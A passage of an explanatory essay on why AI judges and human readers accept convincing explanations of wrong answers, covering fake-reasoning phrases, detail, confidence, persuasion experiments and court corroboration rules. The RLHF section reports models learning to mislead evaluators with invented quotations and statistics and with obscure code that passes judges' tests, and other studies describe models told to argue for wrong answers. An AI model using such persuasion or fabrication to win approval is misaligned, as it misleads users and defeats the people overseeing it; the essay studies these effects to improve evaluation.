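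Short phrases can also change a verdict. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, asked 17 models to choose the better of two answers and placed a phrase such as "Let me think" or "wait wait wait" between them. Accuracy fell by 10% to 15% in the worst cases on questions about which answer people prefer, and typically by 2% to 9% on factual questions. The phrases contain no argument, so the judges seem to be rewarding the appearance of reasoning.

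The wrong answer always came second in this test, so the phrase "Let me think" may instead have led models to take it as the final answer, without making it seem better reasoned. If a judge reads "2+2=4", then "Let me think", then "2+2=5", the last line looks like a correction of the first.

In a further test, Wang and colleagues put the answers in random order and added an argument for the wrong one after both. Brief assertions, such as a claim that most experts agree with the wrong answer, misled the models most, even more than longer arguments in several steps.

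### Letting the judge reason first

The judges in the experiments by Tu and colleagues had to give a one-word verdict without first reasoning through the trace. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compared judges that could reason first with judges that could not. Reasoning helped on mathematics and code, where a judge has to verify steps. On factual recall, the two kinds of judge usually agreed, and in some cases reasoning made the verdict worse by bringing in irrelevant considerations. If the judges in Tu and colleagues' experiments had reasoned first, their mathematics results might therefore have improved, while their Natural Questions results might have changed little.

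The effect also depends on the model. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) compared model and human marks on computer-science exams. Turning on reasoning cut one Gemini model's average error from 3.34 points to 2.05, while a newer Gemini model's error rose from 1.23 to 1.39, a difference that could be due to chance.

Models trained to reason at length are not necessarily harder to mislead. Wang and colleagues found that phrases like "Let me think" changed the verdicts of reasoning models more often than those of standard models, but that reasoning models were more robust on factual questions with a fabricated argument. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) discusses how a judge can also use its reasoning to justify a verdict hinted at elsewhere in the prompt.

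A judge may also check a lot, but check the wrong things. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined judges' reasoning on ARC puzzles, where the solver must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. In 89% to 100% of cases where a judge accepted a wrong answer, it had adopted the explanation's proposed rule and gone through the explanation's own worked examples without testing the rule on the grid that mattered.

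### Newer judges and questions about images

Model judges from 2026 are still affected by explanations. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge GPT-5.4 mini's answers to 180 questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. Of these answers, 84 were correct and 96 were incorrect. The judges always saw the image, so they could check the answer against it.

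Adding a post-hoc explanation raised the judges' average acceptance of wrong answers from 57.6% to 70.3%, and adding a reasoning trace raised it to 71.4%. Acceptance of right answers rose almost as much, from 76.7% to 87.4% and 88.3%, respectively. The judges' accuracy fell by less than 2 points. Their average *c* fell by about 0.4, and *d′* showed no clear change. On average, the explanations made the judges more lenient, much as explanations did for people in the trivia experiment by Kim and colleagues.

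The judges were responding to the content of the explanations. Generic text made them slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter.

Cai and colleagues also tested 70 easy questions, which the judges themselves answered correctly 93% of the time. The judges rejected 84% of the deliberately wrong answers to these questions when they saw no explanation, and 77% when they saw a persuasive one. Being able to answer the question therefore largely protects a judge, but not completely.

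Two of the more recent models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, were exceptions and rejected more of the wrong answers in the main test when given explanations. Gemini responded little to the content of the explanations, while Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But explanations misled Luna in the usual way on a separate set of questions about objects in photographs, so a judge that resists them on one task may not resist them on another.

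Asking judges to reason before giving a verdict did not remove the effect. Telling them to decide conservatively helped on average, but the benefit varied widely. With persuasive explanations, that instruction raised one model's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowered another's by 1 point.

### Whether models or people shift more

Few studies give people and models the same explanations. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) did so in *Arguments that Alter Minds* with 100 commonsense questions, using one right and one wrong option for each. One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right option was a bedroom. GPT-4o wrote one rationale arguing for each option and one arguing against it. The researchers collected 3,000 ratings from people and 13,600 from 17 models, on a scale from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely").

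The table shows how average ratings changed when an option came with a rationale supporting it. The first figure is for questions about social situations and the second for general commonsense questions. The last row, calculated from the other two, shows the change in the rating gap between right and wrong options.

| | People | OpenAI models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong option | +0.47, +0.45 | +0.88, +1.03 | +0.82, +0.92 |
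| Right option | −0.26, −0.44 | +0.26, +0.25 | +0.42, +0.31 |
| Gap between them | −0.73, −0.89 | −0.62, −0.78 | −0.40, −0.61 |

Models raised their ratings of wrong options about twice as much as people did. A preference for text by related models can't account for much of this increase. OpenAI's models might have favoured text by GPT-4o, but the other models' ratings rose nearly as much.

People did worse than either group of models on another measure: the gap between their ratings of right and wrong options narrowed more, because their ratings of right options fell when they read an argument for them. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing that something obvious is "plausible" makes it sound less than certain. However, the human ratings without rationales came from an earlier study. If the people in that study were more generous raters, some of the fall would have nothing to do with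 the rationales.

Rating an answer as plausible is also different from judging it correct. Palta and colleagues point out that a dropped glass could well bounce if it landed on a trampoline. A reader who had not thought of this has some reason to rate "the glass bounces" higher, so not all of the shift in ratings towards wrong options was a mistake.

### When traces make judges too strict

An explanation can also make a judge reject more good work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements, such as a low price and good service. Each recommendation either met every requirement or broke exactly one. When it broke one, a customer review shown to the judge revealed the problem. The trace provided with each recommendation ranged from nothing to a detailed account of checking every requirement.

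The judges caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations on average, whatever the trace. But without labels showing which restaurant each review described, they rejected 39% of good recommendations when given no trace and 60% when given a detailed one. Qwen3-Next-80B rejected 58% with no trace and 96% with the most elaborate one, which included a claim to have double-checked the requirement at issue. The rates for two Claude Opus models rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

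Labelling the reviews reduced these false alarms considerably. Before that, about 60% of the reasons the judges gave for rejecting good recommendations were that they could not connect a review to a restaurant. Even with labels, the three judges from other companies still rejected more good work as the trace became more detailed. Chen and colleagues found that when no review confirmed that a restaurant met a requirement, these judges sometimes concluded that it did not. A more detailed trace lists more claimed checks, so such a judge can find more of them unproven.

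This result conflicts with the image experiment less than it seems to. The restaurant judges had been told that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should verify its claims, and the evidence against a bad recommendation was easy to see. This left almost no errors for the judges to miss, so a trace could do little harm except by making them reject good work. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not show whether a trace could hide harder-to-find errors.

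Both kinds of mistake can spread when a judge provides the reward for training another model. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) studied judges that provided this reward without reference answers. With the judges' usual threshold, the model learned wrong answers that they had rewarded on 7 to 19 of every 100 training questions. A stricter threshold cut this to about 1 in 100, but the model then withheld a correct answer it could have given on 20 to 44 of every 100 new questions.

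### Checking the reasoning itself

Some evaluators ask a judge whether the reasoning is sound as well as whether the answer is right. In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) built a test from 450 mathematical solutions in which people had approved every step. They replaced one step near the middle of each solution with a plausible but illogical one, then asked three models whether that step followed from the ones before it. They also showed the models the original steps to count false alarms.

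| Judge | Illogical steps caught | Sound steps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% |

DeepSeek caught the most bad steps but also wrongly flagged the most good ones. DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 both had a *d′* of about 2.15, while o4-mini's was about 2.7.

The judges did much worse when they had to search a whole solution. They reported an error in 88% to 94% of the altered solutions but identified the right step in only 56% to 68%. They also reported an error in 40% to 55% of the solutions that had none. If a judge reports a mistake in an explanation without identifying the step, the evaluator should therefore ask which step is wrong and check it.

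The same judges were poor at noticing missing steps. When Mittal and Arike removed 70% of the middle steps, the judges still rated the solutions' completeness at about 3 out of 4 on average. A reader can sometimes fill in a missing step, so not every deletion makes a solution inadequate. GPT-4.1, one of the three judges, also produced the reference scores for this test, although it could see the deleted steps when doing so.

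A judge's verdict also depends on which quality the evaluator asks about. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models taking a graduate economics exam, a model judge assessed explanations that the models had volunteered. It marked 93% of them as coherent but only 56% as containing correct reasoning. If an evaluator told the judge to reward answers that follow from their explanations, nearly all of these answers would pass.

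*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested explanations of why requests were denied, in cases with more than one reason for denial. Such an explanation can be true but useless, because fixing the problem it names may not be enough to get the request approved. When asked whether the reasons were correct, three judges gave high scores to 84% to 89% of the explanations. But in a random pair of one explanation that would lead to approval and one that would not, the useful one would score higher only 56% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

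When the judges were asked whether acting on the explanation would work, that figure rose to 97% for GPT-6 Luna and 92% for Gemma-4-31B, but only to 67% for Qwen3.8-27B. This more specific question made the judge work out what would happen if the requester followed the advice, which could fail even when every statement in the explanation was true.

A judge that gives stable verdicts may also miss changes that matter. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, edited scientific claims and asked seven judges whether each claim went beyond its evidence. When an edit changed only the style, the judges kept their verdict about 95% of the time. When an edit changed the correct verdict, for instance by extending a finding from one river basin to all basins, they changed theirs only 32% of the time. Evaluators often check a judge by rewording its inputs and seeing whether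 the verdict stays the same, but a judge that ignored the content would pass that test. Evaluators also need to make small changes that turn a right answer into a wrong one and count how often the verdict changes.

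## Features that make a wrong explanation convincing

Wrong explanations that judges accept tend to be easy to read, full of specific details, free of contradictions and confidently worded. These features often occur together, so it is hard to tell which ones persuade judges. The surest way to find out is to change one feature and keep the others the same. The table does this with an invented defence of the wrong answer that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, given in response to the trivia question about that country.

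| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Yes. Brazil has 300 million of South America's 430 million people, which is about 70%. |
| Less fluent | Yes. Of South America's people, there being 430 million, those in Brazil number 300 million, about 70% thus being the share. |
| Less detailed | Yes. Brazil has well over two-thirds of South America's people. |
| Inconsistent | Yes. Brazil has 300 million of South America's 430 million people, and its 320 million people are about 74% of the total. |
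| Less confident | I think so, but I'm not sure. Brazil has 300 million of South America's 430 million people, which is about 70%. |

All five versions support the same wrong answer, and the contradiction doesn't reveal the right one. Few published experiments are this clean.

Like coherence, each feature is evidence that an answer is right only if right answers have it more often than wrong ones. That depends on who or what wrote the explanation.

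### Fluency and self-consistency

Fluent text gives readers few reasons to stop and question it, and they may take its ease of reading as a sign that the argument is sound. This can be reasonable with human writers, since a student who doesn't understand photosynthesis will usually struggle to write a clear paragraph about it. But a language model can write a clear paragraph that is wrong. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) had three early commercial models defend wrong answers to 500 commonsense questions. People rated the fluency of these explanations between 4.5 and 4.9 out of 5 on average. Explanations of right answers could hardly score much higher, so fluency would barely help readers tell the two apart.

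There is little direct evidence that fluency persuades. Tu and colleagues inserted irrelevant sentences into reasoning traces, which changed more than how smoothly the traces read. Ajwani and colleagues told raters to give low fluency scores to sentences that did not fit together, so those scores partly measure consistency.

Self-consistency is persuasive because a contradiction is one of the few faults a reader can find without knowing the subject, so an explanation without one passes the only test many judges can apply. Consistency is a fair cue to correctness when a model tends to contradict itself on the questions it gets wrong, which weaker models do more often than stronger ones. The human evidence comes mainly from the visible inconsistencies in Kim and colleagues' trivia experiment and the consistency across criteria that Lane and colleagues measured, but neither study deliberately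 varied consistency.

### Detail

Specific facts suggest knowledge. Someone who remembers the small things seems likely to have the big ones right too. But every added claim is also another chance to be wrong. According to the conjunction rule of probability, two claims can't be more likely to be true together than either one is alone:

P(*A* and *B*) ≤ P(*A*)

If an explanation has five independent steps, each 90% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With ten steps, it is about 35%. If the errors are not independent, the chance for five steps can range from 50%, when no two errors occur together, to 90%, when all five always occur together.

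These are the chances that the whole explanation is right, but an answer can be right even if a step is wrong. If explanations with a mistake still reach the right answer a fifth of the time, the answer in the five-step example is about 67% likely to be right. Extra detail adds risk when it introduces new claims, but spelling out a step doesn't necessarily do so, because a solution depends on its calculations whether or not it shows them.

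People often judge a claim more probable when detail is added, although added detail can't make it more probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda as bright, outspoken and concerned about social justice. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. They attributed this to people judging probability by resemblance to the description, since a combination can be more "representative" than one of its parts.

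The online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that another experiment avoids a common objection, which is that readers may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. A separate group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension, and gave higher figures. Each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have read the shorter one as ruling out an invasion. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, much as an AI's explanation supplies reasons for its answer.

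Detail can also persuade when it explains nothing. Bell's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* describes an experiment that Bell and the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus published in 1989. Students read different versions of a trial in which two eyewitnesses disagreed about whether the defendant was the culprit. The defence witness recalled that the culprit had dropped either "a few store items" or "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi". When the prosecution witness admitted that she could not remember the items, 47% of the students voted guilty if the defence witness was vague, but only 6% did if that witness named the sweets and the drink. When nobody asked the prosecution witness about the items, the detail made no significant difference.

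The brand of drink has no bearing on who committed the crime, so the students seem to have used it to decide whose memory was better. Even that inference is doubtful. Bell cites a 1981 study by Wells and Leippe in which people who correctly identified a culprit remembered peripheral details less accurately, perhaps because they had been looking at the face instead.

Other results on testimony are mixed. In *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments*, Bell and Loftus (1988) found that the relative detail of two accounts of a road accident affected how much negligence people assigned to each side. In *Effects of Detail in Eyewitness Testimony on Decisions by Mock Jurors*, an experiment with 283 students, Heath, Grannemann and colleagues (1997) found that both typical and unusual details improved a witness's ratings when the opposing witness gave none. But Bell also reports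 four studies in which minor details had no significant effect on judgements of honesty. The positive results all come from cases with two conflicting witnesses, so trivial detail may matter more when a judge chooses between two AI answers than when a judge reads only one.

Detail also gives a judge more to check. If a judge has a 20% chance of noticing each false claim, an explanation with one false claim will escape detection 80% of the time, but one with five will escape only 33% of the time. Adding false specifics therefore makes a liar more likely to be caught. True specifics have the opposite effect, because they can hide a false one. A judge with time to check only three claims will always find the false one among three, but will find it only 30% of the time among ten. Detail therefore helps a judge most when the judge has the knowledge and time to check it.

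### Length and expressed confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues varied the length of explanations separately from the confidence they expressed. In the main experiment, 179 people each read 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was right. The models had written nine texts for each answer, combining high, medium or low confidence with a long explanation, a short one or none. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. Texts without an explanation, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", had about nine words.

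People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanations were long. But they did not become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With long explanations, they were more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one 54% of the time, compared with 57% without explanations and 50% for guessing. The statistical evidence moderately favours no real difference between the 54% and the 57%.

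The longer texts also made more claims, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from that of detail. To do that, the researchers would have had to lengthen some explanations by repetition alone. The participants also knew little that would help them check the extra claims. When they overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right only 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. Experts might have made better use of the longer explanations.

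Expressed confidence strongly affected people's estimates. For all three models, the estimates were highest when the text expressed certainty, lower when it said "somewhat sure" and lowest when it said not sure. Listeners have good reason to respond to such phrases, because a speaker who knows the limits of their own knowledge can warn others about them. The texts without explanations test this effect best because they differed only in the phrase about certainty, but the main published comparisons combine all three lengths. In the longer texts, the reasoning sometimes changed too. When GPT-3.5 had to sound unsure of its correct answer to a question about two carts that collide and stick together, it added that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible.

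Confident wording is a reliable cue only when it reflects a signal that tracks correctness. These models had such a signal, since the probabilities they assigned to their own answers ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did so only 59% to 60% of the time, so the explanations conveyed little of the information in the probabilities.

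Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's probability, such as "not sure" with a low probability. In this subset, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who had read ordinary explanations. The researchers simulated this using ratings they had already collected, and they chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high to give good results, although they report that the exact cut-offs mattered little. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, perhaps because people can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing which other answer is right.

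### How models defend a wrong answer

Ajwani and colleagues also examined how their models argued. For each of the 500 questions, they picked a "second-best" answer that they considered only slightly worse than the correct one. They told a model to convince the audience that this answer was "definitely correct". For example, when the question was what the government sometimes has too much of, the correct option was "control" and the model had to defend "trouble".

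People rated how convincing each wrong answer was, from 1 to 5, before and after reading an explanation. The average rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's and from 3.74 to 3.84 with ChatGPT's. All three rises were statistically significant, but only GPT-4's was large. The starting ratings should have been about equal, because people gave them before seeing any explanation. They differed by up to 0.78 points, more than any of the rises, so the comparison between models is unreliable. The study also had no group that rated the answers twice without reading an explanation.

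The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to look for ten persuasive strategies in the explanations. Depending on the model, 79% to 90% of the explanations for commonsense questions presented the wrong answer as better than the other options, and 67% to 79% selected evidence in its favour. Detailed scenarios appeared in 63% of GPT-4's explanations but in about 30% of the other models'. Appeals to authority were rare. Some of these figures reflect the instructions, which were to argue strongly and give reasons why the other options were wrong. The researchers did not analyse explanations of right answers, which may use the same strategies just as often.

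The most common strategy on a second task, found in more than 90% of explanations, was to reframe the question. The task was to decide whether one sentence guarantees the truth of another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). In one example, the first sentence described two young boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles from a dirt path into water. The second stated that two boys were throwing pebbles into water, which must be true if the first sentence is. GPT-4 had to defend "neutral" and wrote that the second sentence was accurate but left out the clothes and the path. Both points are true, but they address whether the second sentence includes everything in the first, which is a different question. A judge who checked only the facts would find no error, so a judge also needs to check which question the explanation answers.

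A later experiment, reported in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), measured how such arguments affect people's answers. In it, 888 people took a ten-question quiz for money. Some took it alone, and the rest chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for persuading them. For each question, the persuader had to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

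| | Persuader argued for right answer | Persuader argued for wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone answered 70.2% of the questions correctly. Claude's arguments for wrong answers lowered accuracy by 15.1 percentage points. In a follow-up, DeepSeek-V3's lowered it by 17.5 points. Both drops include the effect of the recommendation itself.

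Liu and colleagues also looked for features of the text that might explain Claude's advantage. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the humans. Its text also required a higher reading level, so persuasion does not depend on simple language. Claude used more words of extreme certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", and people complied more when these words were more frequent. When the researchers considered five features together, only the extreme words significantly accounted for part of Claude's advantage, and text length no longer did. However, the researchers did not vary the wording at random, so the extreme words may only accompany another persuasive feature. DeepSeek used them even more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall.

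The effect also faded with experience. Compliance with Claude's arguments for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while compliance with its arguments for right answers did not change significantly. About half of Claude's arguments were for wrong answers, so people had far more chances to notice its unreliability than users of a model that is usually right would have.

### How approval selects for persuasion

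Training can make a model's errors more persuasive even if no one tells it to argue for wrong answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, people judge a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to imitate their judgements. Developers train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people more readily approve of wrong answers that have certain features, training favours those features.

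Suppose that judges approve 60% of wrong answers with elaborate explanations and 30% of wrong answers with plain ones. If the model's next set of answers has the same mix as the approved ones, the ratio of elaborate to plain wrong answers doubles in every round. After *n* rounds it is

ratio after *n* rounds = starting ratio × (0.6 / 0.3)ⁿ

The table assumes that half of all answers are right at first and that the wrong ones include one elaborate answer for every nine plain ones. It also assumes that judges approve 80% of the right answers.

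| Rounds of selection | Elaborate share of wrong answers | Wrong-answer acceptance | Share of all answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 18% | 35% | 71% |
| 3 | 47% | 44% | 92% |
| 5 | 78% | 53% | 97% |

In this example, the model improves greatly while the judges' standards stay the same, but its remaining errors become harder to catch. Elaborate explanations also become less useful as a warning sign or a reassurance, because judges can no longer expect wrong answers to look plain. If the model could not produce any right answers, the second and third columns would be the same and the last would stay at zero. Selection would then only make the errors more persuasive. Real training adjusts a model gradually and doesn't copy the approved answers exactly, but it pushes the model in the same direction.

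### Models trained on human feedback

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with small models from 2023. One model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs. For the questions, the researchers tried a "task-specific" reward model, trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and a "general" one, trained on the preferences of chatbot users. For the programs, the reward depended on passing two simple tests.

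People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The 35 judges of the answers had three minutes for each and could consult the passage. The ten judges of the programs, all students with programming experience, had ten minutes and could run the code. The table gives the share of all their verdicts that were wrong, and their wrong-answer acceptance on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

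| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts | Wrong-answer acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised the judges' approval of the outputs by 6 to 14 points but barely changed how often they were correct. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

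The judges' comments suggest that consistent arguments and invented evidence helped persuade them. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, it argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. In one answer about open-access publishing, it made up quotations with precise figures for the economic benefits. A judge wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

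The programs, by contrast, became harder to read, with more complex structure and fewer separate functions. Judges who could not follow the logic relied on a few simple tests of their own, which the trained model's faulty programs often passed. One such program passed all of a judge's tests but only 27% of the full set. An earlier version passed 58% of the full set, but its clearer layout made the mistake easy to find. Poor readability can therefore also make a wrong answer more convincing, if it stops the judge from checking.

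Later work casts serious doubt on the question-answering results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, examined the original code and found that the reward models never received the passages and the model being trained received only the beginning of each one. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, another version of the critique published in ICLR Blogposts, reports that about 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

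They then used a newer model, let it reason step by step, and gave both it and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When the newer model was trained with the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the right answers, but it may not be the only reason the original training went wrong.

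The original experiment resembles the version of the selection example in which the model cannot produce right answers. The model had little to gain except by sounding right, and the reward model had no means of detecting its errors. In a response published with the critique, Wen and colleagues argue that developers often shorten texts to save computing power, and that real judges don't have time to check long passages either. The second point is reasonable, but a hurried judge can still catch some errors by looking at the passage, which these reward models could not do. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human judgements, which remain good evidence that the trained model's wrong answers were more convincing, but it is unclear how often ordinary training would produce such answers.

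The programming experiment had similar but milder faults. About 30% of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a strict limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore the stronger evidence that training on approval can make errors harder to catch, but it comes from only ten judges, and the rise in their wrong verdicts was barely significant.

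## Requiring independent corroboration

A judge who cannot tell whether a convincing explanation is sound needs evidence from another source. Courts have needed such evidence when dealing with accomplices, confessions and lone witnesses, and their corroboration rules define what kind counts.

### What courts accept as corroboration

The classic English definition of corroboration comes from *R v Baskerville* (1916), a case about accomplices, who may blame someone else to help themselves. In the passage quoted in Alexi's *What constitutes corroboration in a sexual assault case?*, the court required "independent testimony" that tends to connect the accused with the crime. It had to support the claims both that a crime had taken place and that the accused had committed it. In *Leo Paul Hubin v. His Majesty the King* (1927), the Supreme Court of Canada applied this definition to a sexual offence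 against a girl under 14 and required evidence independent of the girl.

Independent evidence is therefore not enough if it supports the wrong point. In the "21 Guns" example, a website confirming that the video has a female lead would be independent of the model, but it would not show whether she was Amanda Kessel.

Many American courts also refuse to convict on a confession without other evidence that the crime took place. An English case shows why. In 1660 William Harrison disappeared from Chipping Campden, and his servant John Perry said he had helped his own mother and brother murder him. The authorities hanged all three Perrys even though nobody had found a body, and Harrison came home in 1662.

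Scotland requires corroboration for every crime. The High Court of Justiciary's *Reference by His Majesty's Advocate against CLB* (2023) restated that evidence from at least two sources must support both the claim that the crime happened and the claim that the accused did it. The second source need not point to guilt by itself, as long as it supports the eyewitness. The court also overruled a 1997 decision and held that when other people see a complainer (the alleged victim) in distress soon after an alleged rape, their evidence can corroborate her whole account.

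A year later, Lord Carloway, then Scotland's most senior judge, went further in *References by His Majesty's Advocate against PG and JM* (Carloway, 2024). He held that what a complainer tells someone soon after the crime can corroborate her later testimony, even about who did it. The majority reasoned that the listener is a separate witness, and that a complainer who speaks promptly has little time to invent a story.

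Lady Paton dissented on the question of identity. She imagined a petrol station employee who runs out after a robbery and shouts to a driver that he recognised the gunman as Peter Smith, a local man. The employee is honest but mistaken. The driver can confirm the employee's distress and words, but only the employee saw the gunman's face, so there is still "one single source" for the name. She also cited guidance for Scottish judges, which warns that two witnesses who heard the same confession may amount to only one source.

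The two views partly concern different errors. The driver's evidence counts against the possibility that the employee made up the accusation weeks later, but it doesn't help show whether he misjudged a face, because he would have shouted the same name whether or not he was right.

In another dispute, *His Majesty's Advocate against PK* (2026), prosecutors asked the High Court of Justiciary whether forensic proof of intercourse can corroborate an allegation of rape when that proof alone fits consensual sex equally well. After the case, Roddy Dunlop, who heads the professional body for Scottish advocates, the Faculty of Advocates, warned in *The death of corroboration* that Scotland had effectively abolished the requirement for corroboration.

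*S v Gentle*, a 2005 South African judgment that the High Court of Justiciary quoted in 2023, sets out a more precise test. Corroboration must make the complainant's account more likely and the accused's account less likely on the point in dispute. Proof of sex therefore does not corroborate rape if both people agree that they had sex, but it would contradict an accused who denies any sexual contact, as the man in the 2023 case did.

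### The cost of insisting on it

Many crimes happen in private, so a true accusation may have no independent support. A court that always requires it will acquit some guilty people. Carloway argued that rules hinder justice when they stop a jury from reaching a just conclusion on all the relevant testimony. Barclay writes in *Corroboration case is Lord Carloway's magnum opus* that Carloway had proposed abolishing the requirement as early as 2011. In COPFS's *Statement on Lord Advocate references to the Court of Appeal*, Scotland's chief prosecutor welcomed the 2024 ruling and predicted better access to justice for many more victims.

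England relaxed some of its corroboration rules partly because they rested on prejudice. Judges there once had to warn juries about relying on the uncorroborated word of a child, an accomplice or the complainant in a sexual case. Parliament ended the compulsory warnings for children in 1988 and for the other two groups in 1994. Scotland's High Court of Justiciary criticised some older Commonwealth decisions for relying on the "false notion" that women and children are less credible than men.

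England still requires corroboration for perjury. According to the 2010 judgment *Cooper, R v* (The National Archives), the corroborating evidence can be a document, such as an incriminating letter, but it must come from a source independent of the first witness.

A strict rule would have a similar drawback in AI evaluation. Suppose independent evidence is available for 60% of a model's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. A judge who rejects every answer without such evidence can accept at most 60% of the right ones. An evaluator can avoid much of this loss by weighing evidence by how independent it is, instead of requiring corroboration for every verdict.

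### A test for evidence about AI answers

Applied to an AI's answer, the South African test becomes a practical question: would this evidence probably look different if the answer were wrong? Bayes' rule turns the reply into a number. If *E* is the evidence, then

odds of being right after *E* = odds before *E* × P(*E* | right) / P(*E* | wrong)

Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a 70% chance means odds of 70/30, or about 2.33. The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. When it is 1, the evidence is equally likely either way, so it doesn't change the odds.

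The table compares two hypothetical pieces of evidence about an answer that starts with a 70% chance of being right. One is agreement from a similar model. The other is a separate test, such as substituting a solution back into the original equation.

| | Similar model agrees | Answer passes separate test |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if the answer is right | 95% | 95% |
| Probability if the answer is wrong | 80% | 10% |
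| Likelihood ratio | 1.19 | 9.5 |
| Chance of being right after agreement or a pass | 73.5% | 95.7% |
| Chance of being right after disagreement or a failure | 36.8% | 11.5% |

The similar model and the test confirm right answers equally often, but they confirm wrong answers at different rates. Disagreement from the similar model almost halves the chance that the answer is right, while agreement raises it by less than four percentage points.

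Asking more similar models may not help. If ten models always gave the same answer as one another, the correct figure after all ten agreed would still be 73.5%, the same as after one agreed. An evaluator who treated the ten agreements as independent would multiply the odds by 1.19 ten times and get about 93%.

### Ranking the available evidence

The table lists common kinds of evidence, roughly from least to most independent.

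| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| More detail from the same model | Contradictions, and claims that are easy to check | A false belief behind the answer |
| Repeated samples from the same model | Random slips | Mistakes the model makes every time |
| A different model | Mistakes peculiar to the first model | Mistakes both models make |
| A source lookup | Claims that the source contradicts | Whether the source is right and supports the exact claim |
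| A separately obtained reference answer | A final answer that differs from it | Whether it is right, current and the only acceptable answer |
| Running code | Wrong calculations, or failures on the tested inputs | Untested inputs, and whether the code does what the question asked |
| A machine-checked proof | Any invalid step | Whether the formal statement matches the question |

This order is only a guide, because a check can be independent of one mistake but not of another. If asked for more detail about the earlier invented claim that Brazil has 300 million of South America's 430 million people, the model might supply made-up state populations that add up to 300 million. A program that divides 300 by 430 would confirm the answer of about 70%, because the arithmetic is right even though the input is wrong. Looking up Brazil's population would expose the mistake.

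Repeated samples have the same weakness as the employee's shout at the petrol station. They help if the error was a one-off, but if the model is consistently wrong, they will repeat the error. A model judge's verdicts can also be consistent but wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small LLM judges gave highly repeatable results that correlated only weakly with a human panel's ratings.

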